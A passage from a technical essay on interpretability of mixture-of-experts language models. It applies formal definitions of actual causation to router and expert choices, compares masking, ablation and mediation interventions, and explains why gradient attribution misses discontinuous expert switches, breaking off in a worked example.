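- **Lee and Bareinboim:** Billy throws whether or not Suzy does, so one may set BT to 0. If neither child throws, the bottle survives, and neither change alone would save it. SH also changes and is itself a cause. Finally, suppose Suzy had not thrown. Changing that to a throw would shatter the bottle whatever Billy did, so her not throwing fails the condition of dependence. Her throw is a cause.

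Billy's throw is not a cause under any of these definitions. Under Lee and Bareinboim's, for example, it fails the production condition, because BH is 0 in the actual case and stays 0 after the changes that would save the bottle.

| Definition | Router's choice | Suzy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | cause | cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | not a cause | not a cause |
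| CNESS | cause | cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | not a cause | cause |

Most people would agree with the last row, and Lee and Bareinboim present this as the main advantage of their definition.

The comparison is a little unfair to Beckers and Vennekens. Lee and Bareinboim date the definition they test to 2018, but Beckers explains that it comes from his and Vennekens's 2017 paper. Their 2018 paper, *A principled approach to defining actual causation*, adds timing information to handle cases like Suzy and Billy. This makes no difference to the router's choice, because the asymmetry between A and B doesn't depend on which arrives first.

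### When a backup has the same equations as a switch

Lee and Bareinboim argue that any definition that rejects switches must also reject preemption when the model is coarse enough. Let X be 1 if Suzy throws and B be 1 if Billy is ready to throw. Without variables for the rocks hitting the bottle, the equation for the shattering is:

Y = X or (B and not X)

Billy is ready, so B is 1, and the equation becomes Y = X or not X. Removing C1 and C2 from the router model gives Y = S or not S. These are the same equation with different letters, so a definition that uses only equations and values must treat them the same way. Lee and Bareinboim conclude that telling preemption from switching depends on how the case is modelled. The model has to include intermediate variables, such as whose rock hit the bottle, that show how the result came about.

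The argument is valid, but it depends on treating B as fixed. If B remains a variable, the equation is logically equivalent to Y = X or B. They use this equation for two fires, either of which would have burned down a building on its own, and they count both fires as causes. By the same calculation, Suzy's throw and Billy's readiness are both causes in the coarse model. Halpern similarly points out that a model with only the two throws cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy. Crediting Suzy alone therefore requires the intermediate variables.

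Intermediate variables are not always enough, either. Suppose Billy sees Suzy throw and holds back, as the supervisor does when the trainee assassin shoots. Lee and Bareinboim call this early preemption and acknowledge that, in the usual model, their definition does not count Suzy's throw as a cause. Adding the trainee's bullet to the assassin model does not help, because the model then has the same equations as the router example.

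This is a significant weakness, because the trainee is one of the clearest examples of a cause in the literature. Lee and Bareinboim suggest two ways to recover the expected answer. The first is to record who killed the victim as part of the result, so that "killed by the trainee" and "killed by the supervisor" are different outcomes. The second uses the legal doctrine that a voluntary act by another person breaks the causal chain. It treats the supervisor's decision as independent of the trainee's, so we can hold that decision fixed.

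The legal remedy doesn't apply to a neural network, because expert B makes no voluntary decisions. We can still record which expert produced the result, but that amounts to asking whether the router caused the score to come from A, and nobody doubts that it did.

Beckers and Vennekens separate the two cases by asking whether the backup could have failed. The supervisor might have lost his nerve or missed, so the victim's death could have depended on the trainee, and their definition then counts the trainee's shot as a cause. A second railway track is a much more reliable backup than the supervisor. To test this explanation, they imagine a trainee who can only flip a railway switch while the victim lies tied to the rails beyond the point where the two tracks rejoin. The victim will die whatever the trainee does, and they find it intuitive that flipping the switch did not cause the death.

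Their test is easier to apply to a neural network than to the assassin example, because one can force the router to pick B on the same prompt and measure the score. If the score is still 3.0 and the computation is deterministic, B would certainly have produced the same score, and the router is a switch on that prompt. If the score falls, it depends on the router's choice.

### Is expert B a backup for expert A?

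In the original model, expert A's output passes the but-for test, and all five definitions count it as a cause. C2 depends on S alone, so setting C1 to 0 leaves S at 1 and C2 at 0, and Y falls to 0.

But an experimenter could also remove A before the router makes its selection, by setting A's score to minus infinity. This is called masking. The router then has to pick B, and the answer score remains 3.0. A model of this intervention needs a different equation for B:

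C2 = not C1; Y = C1 or C2

B is now a backup for A, just as the supervisor is for the trainee. One could also add a variable R, which is 1 if B is available and 0 if the experimenter has masked B too. The equation for B would then be C2 = R and not C1, which has the same form as the equation for Billy's rock.

| Definition | B runs only if the router picks it | B runs whenever A does not | B runs whenever A does not, unless B is masked |
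|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | cause | cause | cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| CNESS | cause | cause | cause |
| Lee and Bareinboim | cause | not a cause | cause |

Each entry records whether A's output counts as a cause of the score. The result of the but-for test depends on where in the layer one intervenes. If one deletes A's output after the selection, B stays off and the score falls to 1.0. If one masks A before the selection, B takes over and the score remains 3.0. Both interventions are valid, but the first measures what A supplied, while the second tests whether the model needed A to supply it.

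Lee and Bareinboim's answer also depends on whether the model includes R, the variable for B's availability. Masking A has the same effect with or without R, since B is available. But masking A does not change R, so including R allows us to consider the case where both experts are missing. A then counts as a cause, as Suzy's throw does. It is a little worrying that adding R can change the answer when B was available all along.

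### What the experts would have added

The variables C1 and C2 describe which expert ran. Alternatively, one could describe what each expert would add to the score if it ran. Let Z be 1 if A would add 2.0 on this token, and let Q be 1 if B would. The equation for the score is then:

Y = (S and Z) or (not S and Q)

Lee and Bareinboim analyse the same equation for a multiplexer, an electronic component that passes on one of two inputs. A router that picks one of two experts does much the same thing. In a layer that ran both experts and discarded one result, Z and Q would describe actual outputs. In a sparse layer, Q describes an output that B has not computed, but an experimenter can find its value by running B.

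In the example, S, Z and Q are all 1. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, S = 1 is not a cause, this time because it fails the asymmetry requirement. Picking A matters if we suppose that B would have failed, but picking B would have mattered in the same way if we suppose that A would have failed.

The other four definitions also reject the router's choice as a cause of the score. The but-for test fails because Y is still 1 when S is 0. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition only allows Z and Q to be held at 1, which still leaves Y at 1 when S is 0. The definition of Beckers and Vennekens rejects the choice because S = 0 would also have been a NESS-cause of the score. CNESS rejects it because S now affects Y directly, with no separate path for each expert.

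So if the causal model represents what the experts would have added, the router did not cause the score under any of the five definitions. The definitions give different results only when the model represents which expert ran. This is probably the best formal argument for treating the router in the example as a mere switch.

But even this result depends on including both Z and Q. If we assume that A always works and leave out Z, the equation becomes Y = S or (not S and Q), which simplifies to Y = S or Q. This is the equation for the two fires again, so the router's choice now counts as a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's definition. The router gets credit because the model allows for B's failure but not A's, which makes picking A look safe.

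### More than two experts

Real routers choose among many experts, and some of the alternatives would probably lead to a worse answer. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) points out that adding a third railway track that does not rejoin the others can completely change the answers formal definitions give.

Suppose a third expert, D, would add nothing to the score, so the score would have been 1.0 if the router had picked D. For a variable with several possible values, the usual but-for test only requires that some other value would have changed the result. The router's choice of A therefore passes, and the other four definitions also count it as a cause, even if the router gave D the lowest score and was never close to picking it.

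If D would also have added 2.0, the router's choice would again not be a cause under Lee and Bareinboim's definition. In their similar example of a three-way switch, every position turns on the light, so no position is a cause of the light being on. A single bad alternative can therefore be enough to make the router's choice a cause.

Each layer of a real model has so many possible combinations of experts that at least one of them would very likely make a correct answer wrong. Under this version of the but-for test, nearly every routing decision would therefore count as a cause of nearly every correct answer, which would not be very informative.

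A better approach is to name the alternative to the router's choice. Lee and Bareinboim discuss the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's proposal that causal claims have the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*". In this form, picking A rather than D caused the score to be 3.0 rather than 1.0, but picking A rather than B did not. Both statements are true of the same router on the same token.

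### Adding the cause to what one knows

Andreas and Günther (2020) take production to be more central to causation than dependence, and they propose a different kind of definition, based on a strengthened Ramsey test. Roughly, one sets aside what one knows about whether the cause and the result occurred, then adds that the cause occurred and checks whether the result follows. They argue that their definition gives the right answers for preemption, switches and cases with two sufficient causes.

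To see how this could work for a router, let T be 1 if the token's vector contains the information that either expert needs. A then contributes if S and T are both 1, and B contributes if S is 0 and T is 1. Anyone who knows that T is 1 knows that the score is 3.0, whichever expert runs. The score is in doubt only if we set aside the knowledge that T is 1. But then learning that the router picked A is not enough to infer the score, because the token's vector might lack the information, so the router's choice is not a cause.

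Suzy's throw, by contrast, is a cause, even though Billy's would have had the same effect. If we set aside what we know about both throws, the bottle may or may not have shattered, but learning that Suzy threw is enough to infer that it did.

This captures a real difference, because Suzy's throw is enough to break the bottle, whereas picking an expert has no effect unless the expert has something to work with. The trainee's shot also counts as a cause, as long as the model has a variable for whether the supervisor is present. With that variable, Lee and Bareinboim's definition also counts the shot as a cause, just as it counts A's output as a cause in the model with R.

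However, this simple version of the test also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose someone knows that T is 1 but not whether B works. Learning that the router picked A would remove their uncertainty about the score. The router's choice would then count as a cause, as it did in the multiplexer model without Z.

### Applying the definitions to a real network

The researchers who propose these definitions judge them mainly by whether they agree with people's intuitions about short stories. Halpern writes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. Beckers goes further in a 2025 paper, arguing that researchers should first decide what the concept of a cause is for.

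It seems sensible to choose a definition of causation to fit the question, particularly for routers, since few people have intuitions about them. An engineer who wants to know whether she can remove an expert needs to know what happens when another expert takes over. A researcher who wants to know where a fact is stored may care more about which expert supplied it, and there is no obvious reason why the same definition should serve both purposes.

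The examples also use variables with only a few possible values. Beckers and Vennekens note that structural equations can in principle describe continuous quantities, but the literature on causation rarely uses such quantities. Router scores, gate weights and answer scores are all continuous, so applying a definition to them requires deciding which differences matter. If B added 1.9 instead of 2.0, forcing the router to pick B would lower the score from 3.0 to 2.9. The router's choice would then be a but-for cause of a score of at least 3.0, but not of a score of at least 2.5.

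Formal definitions of causation are also hard to compute for large models. Lee and Bareinboim tested their algorithm on random models with up to 20 binary variables. When no variable depended directly on more than three others, the median running time for 20 variables was less than a second. Their implementations of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the Beckers and Vennekens definition and CNESS all exceeded the 10-second limit beyond about 12 variables. Their algorithm's advantage shrank as the variables became more densely connected.

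They also prove that the running time grows only with the square of the number of variables if k, the largest number of direct influences on any variable, and L, the length of the longest causal path, stay fixed. But the bound grows exponentially with k^L, which is 243 when k is 3 and L is 5. The method is a bad fit for transformers because each layer reads a sum of the outputs of all the earlier ones, so both k and L are large.

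OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the smaller open mixture-of-experts models, has 1,024 routed experts across its 16 layers. Anyone applying a formal definition of causation to such a model would first have to reduce it to a few variables, and the two-expert example shows how much the result can depend on which variables they choose.

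## What should be held fixed when a router or an expert is changed?

In the two-expert example, deleting expert A's output lowers the score because B stays off, whereas masking A before the selection does not change the score because the router then selects B. Every experiment on a router or an expert involves a similar choice about what to hold fixed, which can change the result considerably.

### Six ways to intervene

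An experimenter can intervene at six points between the input and output vectors of a mixture-of-experts layer. The table lists them in the order they occur.

| Intervention | Does a replacement expert run? | Gate weights | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the router's input | only if the selection changes | the router recomputes them | What does the router respond to? |
| Change the router's scores | only if the selection changes | the router recomputes them | What if the router had preferred other experts? |
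| Mask an expert before selection | yes, the next in line | depends on how the mask works | Does the model need this expert? |
| Force a route | yes, one that the experimenter picks | the experimenter chooses a rule | What would this other route have led to? |
| Change the gate weights only | no | the experimenter sets them | How much does the mixture matter, given these experts? |
| Zero or patch an expert's output | no | unchanged | What did this expert supply, given this route? |

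The first intervention can also affect the experts, because they receive the same vector as the router. To test the router alone, one has to change only the router's copy. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) takes this approach to models made by merging the weights of other models. A token may take a new route in the merged model because the router's parameters have changed or because the vector it receives has changed. The paper therefore computes the selection for each pairing of the old or new router with the old or new vector. In some cases either change alone alters the route, and in others only the two together do, so a change in routing may not have a single cause.

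Forcing a route at one layer requires deciding how the other layers are routed. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) replaces one selected expert with an unselected one at up to three layers and recomputes the weights by the model's own rule. When it swaps an expert at only one of the three layers, it explicitly assigns the normal experts at the other two, so that single, double and triple swaps all have the same background. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare each normal route only with alternatives that use the same amount of computation, so an alternative cannot perform better just by running more experts.

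Engmann and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used the last intervention in the table.

All six interventions can change the vector that later layers receive, so later routers may also select different experts. The experimenter can allow this (recomputed routing) or make the later layers use the experts from a recorded run (fixed routing). In the two-expert example, A and B add the same amount to the score but leave different second numbers in the vector. If a later router uses that number, forcing the first router to select B could change which expert the later router selects and the final answer.

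Recomputed routing is closer to what would have happened if the router had picked B. Fixed routing makes it easier to say why the answer changed, because it rules out changes in other routing decisions as an explanation. Neither is the correct choice in general, but an experimental result or a gradient estimate is hard to interpret unless we know which one was used.

### Selection and weight usually change together

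It is difficult to bring in an expert without also changing the weight on its output. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), for example, edits the router's scores before the softmax, which affects both which experts run and how heavily the layer weights their outputs.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, show how much the choice of what to hold fixed can matter. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts per layer, and usually added 8 to the score of one chosen expert in each of the 16 middle layers. This raised the chosen expert's gate weight to about 0.96, whereas the highest-scoring expert normally has a weight of about 0.42. The other seven experts were left with a combined weight of about 0.04, so forcing an expert this way is almost the same as turning the others off.

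In one experiment, colons that introduce a type in Python code were steered towards the experts that usually process the colon in clock times. With 6 added to its router score, the chosen expert ranked first at every steered layer. Adding 8 instead could not improve its rank, but it raised the probability of tokens typical of clock times from 0.139 to 0.457. Most of the effect at the higher setting seems to come from the weights given to the experts' outputs.

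On 60 neutral prompts, they then inserted experts that the router often selects for religious words and set their weight directly. At a weight of 0.42, religious words became 3.45 times as probable as without steering. At 0.125, an equal share for one of eight experts, they were 0.95 times as probable, which is no detectable effect. The model rescales the weights afterwards, so the experts received about 0.55 and 0.27. Random experts at the higher weight did not have the same effect, so it also matters which expert runs. But the evidence is not very precise. The interval for the lower weight runs from 0.49 to 1.81, and the increase at the higher weight was not statistically significant on a second list of religious words.

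Athmaram and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that each expert receives the same input as before, so any change in the output comes from the choice of experts. Strictly, this is true only at the first layer they steer. At later layers, the experts and routers receive vectors that the earlier steering has changed.

Masking has a similar problem. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, give an example with four experts whose probabilities after the softmax are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The layer runs the top two at those weights. If one masks the first expert, the third takes its place, but there are two ways to set the weights:

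| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.400 | 0.300 | – | 0.70 |
| Mask, keeping the original weights | – | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| Mask before the softmax | – | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.83 |

Setting expert 1's score to minus infinity gives the last row, because the softmax shares the missing 0.4 among the remaining experts. Expert 2 then gets much more weight, although the experimenter only meant to remove expert 1. Any change in the answer could be due to the loss of expert 1, the addition of expert 3 or the increased weight on expert 2.

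The two versions of masking select the same experts and differ only in whether the gate weights are rescaled, so comparing them tests the effect of the weights alone. Ali and colleagues removed half of the experts in every layer of OLMoE and measured average accuracy on nine tasks. The full model scored 66.76 per cent. The reduced model scored 51.48 with the original weights and 48.08 with rescaled weights. Replacing each missing expert with its average output, a constant, scored 49.09. Bringing in other experts was therefore better than inserting a constant when the original weights were kept, but worse when they were rescaled.

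Rescaling is not always worse. OLMoE's router did not rescale the selected weights during training. Moonlight's and Granite's routers did, and for those two models rescaling worked better when half of the experts were missing. It therefore seems sensible, when masking an expert, to rescale only if the model did so in training, unless the weights are what one wants to study. However, this evidence comes from removing hundreds of experts at a time across whole models, and the weights may matter less when one masks a single expert at one token.

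### Direct and indirect effects

Corrupting a prompt can change the answer by changing the content that the experts process, and it may also do so by changing the route. In mediation analysis, a set of methods for separating the paths by which a cause acts, the route is called the mediator. The effect through the route is called indirect, and the effect that doesn't go through it is called direct.

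Suppose a layer runs one expert at a time. On the clean prompt the router picks A, and on the corrupted prompt it picks B. An experimenter can override the router and measure the answer score for all four combinations:

| | Clean content | Corrupted content |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Expert B | 2.5 | 0 |

Let Y(x, r) be the score with content x and route r, and let R(x) be the route that the router picks for content x. Then R(clean) is A and R(corrupted) is B. The following definitions start from the corrupted run and measure the gain in score from each restoration.

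| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(clean, R(clean)) − Y(corrupted, R(corrupted)) | 3.0 − 0 = 3.0 |
| Controlled direct effect, with A fixed | Y(clean, A) − Y(corrupted, A) | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Controlled direct effect, with B fixed | Y(clean, B) − Y(corrupted, B) | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(clean, R(corrupted)) − Y(corrupted, R(corrupted)) | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 |
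| Natural indirect effect | Y(corrupted, R(clean)) − Y(corrupted, R(corrupted)) | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |

A controlled direct effect uses a route that the experimenter chooses, whereas the natural direct effect uses the route that the corrupted run took. On a single prompt this makes little difference, because the natural direct effect here is the controlled effect with B fixed. It matters when averaging over many prompts, because the controlled effect uses the same route for all of them, which may suit some badly, while the natural effect uses each prompt's own route.

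Restoring the clean route in the corrupted run raises the score by 1.0, while corrupting the route in the clean run lowers it by only 0.5, from 3.0 to 2.5. The effects differ because A's advantage over B is twice as large on corrupted content as on clean content. The first experiment tests whether the clean route is sufficient to recover part of the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary to keep the full answer.

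The separate restorations also add up to too much. The route alone gains 1.0 and the content alone gains 2.5, which makes 3.5, but restoring both only gains 3.0. The difference is the interaction:

(3.0 − 2.5) − (1.0 − 0) = −0.5

The first bracket is A's advantage on clean content, and the second is its advantage on corrupted content. The interaction is negative because the two restorations partly have the same effect. With clean content, B already scores 2.5, so the clean route can add only 0.5.

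Restoring the content first adds 2.5 to the score, and restoring the route then adds 0.5. In the other order, the route adds 1.0 and the content adds 2.0. The total is 3.0 either way, but the route gets a sixth of the credit in the first order and a third in the second. The four scores don't determine which order is right. A rule for dividing the interaction between route and content would be a convention for assigning credit, not a further fact about the network.

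### A measured interaction

In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) ran this kind of experiment on OLMoE. Attention blocks cache vectors for earlier tokens, and engineers sometimes round the cached numbers to save memory (quantization). Gu simulated rounding to 4 bits, which slightly changes the vectors that the routers read, so some tokens take different routes.

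Gu measured the model's prediction error with and without rounding, each time with the routes from the clean run and with those from the rounded run. The table gives the increase in error over the normal model, in nats per token, based on the differences that Gu reports:

| | Routes from the clean run | Routes from the rounded run |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0 | 0.0092 |
| Rounding | 0.0582 | 0.0757 |

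Restoring the clean routes while keeping the rounding removes 0.0175 of the error, or 23 per cent of the total damage. Imposing the bad routes on an otherwise clean model adds 0.0092, or 12 per cent. The difference of 0.0083 is the interaction, and its confidence interval excludes zero. As in the worked example, the choice of route matters more when the content is already damaged.

These effects are small and come from a pilot study of 96 text sequences. The first measure averaged 31 per cent over five repeat runs but was 43 per cent on texts Gu had set aside for a final test. With real 4-bit storage instead of simulated rounding, the interval for the route's share included zero. The finding of an interaction under simulated rounding is probably more reliable than any particular percentage.

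In this experiment, "the route" means the selected experts and their gate weights, because Gu copied both from the recorded run. Copying only the selection and letting the model recompute the weights could give a different share.

### Combinations that never occur

The model itself produces only two of the four scores in the worked example: A with clean content and B with corrupted content. An experimenter must override the router to get the other two, and both the direct and indirect effects depend on them. Gu acknowledges that pairing a clean route with a rounded vector is artificial, and declines to call the resulting measure a natural indirect effect. But the natural effects defined above also require such artificial pairs, so they have the same problem as Gu's measure.

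A mismatched pair may do badly only because the expert was not trained on such inputs, since an expert learns only from the vectors that the router sends it during training. If A had scored 0 on the corrupted content, that might only show that A had never processed anything like it. Halpern's appeal to normality in the railway case would suggest disregarding mismatched pairs.

However, disregarding them would leave only the total effect, because route and content always change together in ordinary use. A less drastic option is to measure how unusual each pair is. If the router scored A nearly as high as B on the corrupted prompt, running A is a small departure from normal behaviour. If A ranked last of 128 experts, the result is much weaker evidence of how the model works.

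Ablation can also create states that never otherwise occur, and its result depends on what replaces the missing signal. Suppose an expert's weighted contribution to the answer score is 6 on this token, 5 on average and 4 on another input.

- **Zero ablation** lowers the score by 6. This counts everything the expert supplies, including a constant part that later layers may have come to rely on.
- **Mean ablation** lowers it by 1. This counts only what is special about the expert's output on this token.
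- **Resampled ablation** uses the value from the other input and lowers it by 2. The replacement is an output that the expert really produces, but the result depends on which input one chooses.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can all be useful, but they measure different things. Experts complicate the choice because the router doesn't select a given expert on most inputs. For mean ablation, one can average the expert's output only over the tokens that reach it, as Ali and colleagues do, or count its contribution as zero on the other tokens, which gives a much smaller average. For resampling, Lu and colleagues treat an unselected expert's contribution as zero, so copying its value from a run that didn't use it is the same as zero ablation.

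Averaging works even less well for a router. Suppose a router picks one of three experts, and its scores are (5, 3, 0) on half of all tokens and (0, 3, 5) on the other half. The average is (2.5, 3, 2.5), so using the average scores would always select the second expert, which no token normally uses. Copying the scores from another token gives a selection that the router does make, but for a different vector.

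### Comparing like with like

In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) copied router scores between runs in this way in nine mixture-of-experts models. They used 290 pairs, each with two solutions to the same problem, one correct up to a certain step and one with its first error at that step. The model judged whether the step was correct. They scored each judgement as positive if the model leaned towards "incorrect" and negative if it leaned towards "correct".

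Exchanging the router scores within a pair can move each judgement towards the other solution's label even if the router scores don't carry the judgement. Suppose the model gives the correct step −1 and the wrong step +1, and the exchange merely disrupts the model's judgements, so that both go to 0. Each judgement has then moved by 1 in the direction we would expect if the router scores had carried it across.

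Du and colleagues therefore also kept the recipient solution fixed and inserted router scores into it, first from a correct step and then from a wrong step in another problem. If the routing carries information about correctness that the model uses, the two insertions should have different effects.

Swapping the router scores within pairs at all routed layers shifted the judgements of all nine models more than random changes of the same size did. But when the recipient was held fixed, scores from wrong steps clearly shifted only one of the nine models toward answering "incorrect". Copying the whole vector after a single layer did so in eight, which suggests that the test can detect information about whether a step is right when it is present. The routing affects these judgements, but it rarely seems to do so by passing that information to the rest of the model.

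Copying the whole vector replaces much more of the computation, because the vector contains results from attention and from earlier layers. Its larger effect therefore does not show that routing is unimportant. Du and colleagues also warn against treating the router's scores, the experts' output and the vector after the layer as successive stages whose effects add up.

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, give an even clearer example of a result that depends on what is held fixed. They studied why running several experts on one token helps. One theory is that each expert handles a different part of the token's vector.

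To test this, they took each expert and found the 128 directions that best describe the vectors it usually receives. They counted the part of a new vector that lies within those directions as the part the expert covers. They then went through the selected experts in order of router score and measured what share of the still-uncovered part each one covered. The experts run at the same time, so they used this order only for the analysis.

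The study compared the selected experts with control experts that handle a similar number of tokens. In the first comparison, each control came after other controls. In the second, it came after the experts that the router had actually ranked higher for that token. The study covered three layers each of OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, giving 39 combinations of layer and rank, excluding first rank.

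| What each control expert follows | Lower-ranked selected experts against controls |
|---|---|
| Other control experts | worse in 39 of 39 cases |
| The experts that the router really ranked higher | better in 39 of 39 cases |

Invented numbers can illustrate the reversal. Suppose a selected expert covers 10 per cent of what the higher-ranked experts leave, and a control covers 12 per cent of what other controls leave. The selected expert looks worse, but it had a harder job, because the higher-ranked experts suit the token well and have already covered most of what a good expert could add. If the control had to follow them too, it might cover only 8 per cent.

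The second comparison is the right one for judging whether the router picked a suitable expert. It suggests the router did, even at the lower ranks, though the advantage is small, at 0.1 to 4 percentage points of the uncovered part. The 39 cases are also not independent, since they come from only nine layers and reuse the same tokens at different ranks.

To test whether a selected expert is an especially good partner for the other selected experts or just a good choice in general, Tian and colleagues compared it with the highest-scoring unselected expert. They did this both after the real higher-ranked experts and after alternatives to them. In all 39 cases, the selected expert covered more on average than the unselected one, but its advantage was smaller after the real experts than after the alternatives. This is another negative interaction, and it counts against the theory that the router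 combines experts that cover separate parts of the vector.

None of these comparisons involved removing an expert from a running model. They concern the experts' input vectors and do not directly measure their outputs, and two experts with similar inputs can produce quite different outputs. In a separate test, Tian and colleagues froze the route and added the selected experts one at a time in order of score. Adding the next expert reduced the prediction error in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In DeepSeek-MoE, only 4 of 15 additions clearly helped.

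The gains shrank quickly with rank. At layer 16 of OLMoE, the second expert reduced the error by 0.091 nats and the eighth by only 0.003. But the eighth expert could only reduce the error that the first seven had left, so 0.003 doesn't measure what it would contribute without them. Tian and colleagues found that replacing the seven lower-ranked experts together at the same layer did more damage than replacing the first.

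## Why do gradient methods miss a change of expert?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests, so testing many components takes a lot of compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that a language model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron values on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate effects from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the answer score changes as an internal value changes. A single backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers, gives the gradients for every component.

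These estimates can work well when the score changes smoothly. But when a router replaces one expert with another, the score can change suddenly.

### Estimating a patch from a slope

Let a be a component's output in one run, a′ its output in another, and M the answer score as a function of that output. Activation patching measures M(a′) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates the same quantity as

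M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the score at a. If the component is a single number that rises from 2.0 to 2.5, and the score rises at a rate of 0.4, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all the components.

The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, so it is inaccurate where the score curves. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in attention. If a head already gives nearly all of its attention to one token, a small change in its inputs has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though the full change might move the attention elsewhere. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. They also found that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, and then a small error in either can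 make the estimate far too small.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature of the score:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. It would be enormous for a large model, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ without computing all of H. When the change is large, Zhang and Wang split it into K equal steps and measure the slope and curvature at the start of each. If the curvature varies gradually, their upper bound on the error shrinks with the square of K, so doubling the number of steps cuts the bound to a quarter.

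This works well in some models without routers. On a task where Llama-3.1-8B has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the error for the five most important attention heads was 19.8 per cent with ordinary attribution patching. One second-order step reduced it to 8.4 per cent and five steps to 3.5 per cent. The gains were much smaller on factual questions, where five steps reduced the error from 53.2 to 48.7 per cent. In the smaller Pythia-410M, one second-order step overshot and raised the error on the names task from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent, but five steps brought it down to 18.0 per cent.

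### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients uses slopes from the whole path between two inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the credit for input feature i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is a baseline such as a black image, F is the model's output, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Practitioners usually sample the slope at 20 to 300 points to approximate the integral.

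"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only the gradient there gives x no credit. Integrated Gradients also samples the rising part, so it gives x a credit of 1, the whole change in the function.

The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, if F meets two conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues state that F must be "differentiable almost everywhere", and they add in a footnote that it must also be continuous everywhere. A mixture-of-experts model that selects its top K experts seems to meet the first condition, but it does not meet the second.

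### The jump at a tie

Engineers have long known about this. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on sparse mixture-of-experts layers, mentions "theoretically scary discontinuities" in top-K selection, but reports no problem with them in practice. Its concern was training, and the router can still learn as long as K is more than 1, because the weights of the selected experts then have nonzero gradients. That doesn't show that a gradient also measures the effect of the selection.

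Suppose a token's vector changes gradually, and the score of an unselected expert q rises until it equals that of p, the selected expert with the lowest score.

1. When the scores of p and q are equal, the softmax in Mixtral's formula would give either expert the same weight, g.
2. Replacing p with q leaves the total in the softmax unchanged, so the other selected experts keep their weights.
3. Just before the tie, the layer's output is the contribution of the other experts plus g · E_p(x). Just after it, the output is the same contribution plus g · E_q(x).
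4. The output therefore jumps by g · (E_q(x) − E_p(x)).

The result is the same if the model applies the softmax before selecting, because equal scores still give equal weights.

A gradient taken before the tie cannot include this jump, because q has not run and cannot affect the score. After the tie, the gradient measures how the score responds while q runs. Neither gradient measures the effect of switching from p to q. The gradient credits the router for weighting the experts but not for selecting them. With K = 1 in Mixtral's formula, the weight is always 1, so the gradient gives the router no credit.

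The weight g is the smallest of K weights that sum to at most 1, so it cannot exceed 1/K, which is a half in Mixtral and an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In Mixtral's version with K = 1, the layer's output jumps by the full difference between the two experts' outputs. A small jump in one layer can still have a larger effect on the answer if it makes later routers change their selections too.

If the experts produce the same output for that token, there is no jump. The score may also stay the same when the outputs differ, as it does when B replaces A in the two-expert example. Ignoring the selection therefore causes an error in a gradient method only when the choice of expert affects the score.

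*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) confirms that exact ties take up none of the volume of the space of possible vectors. Ties still matter because a moving vector can cross them, just as a person walking to the other side of a field has to cross a line that divides it, even though the line has no area. The paper proves that a randomly drifting vector will reach a tie sooner or later, and that the first tie it reaches almost certainly involves only two experts, as in the derivation above.

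They also measured a jump in the output of a small image model that selects 4 of 32 experts. The jump remained however small they made the step across the boundary. They chose this point because its jump was large, so the result doesn't tell us how large a typical jump is.

When router scores are linear in the token's vector, the vectors that lead to a given route form a convex region, so a straight path between two of them never leaves it. If the route is the same at both ends of a straight path, that layer therefore adds no jump of its own. Checking only the endpoints is less reliable for later layers, because their vectors usually follow a curve and may leave the region and come back.

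### A worked example

Suppose a router switches experts at t = 0.5 on a path from t = 0 to t = 1. The answer score is 1.0 + 0.2t before the switch and 3.0 + 0.2t after it.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model at both ends | 3.2 − 1.0 | 2.2 |
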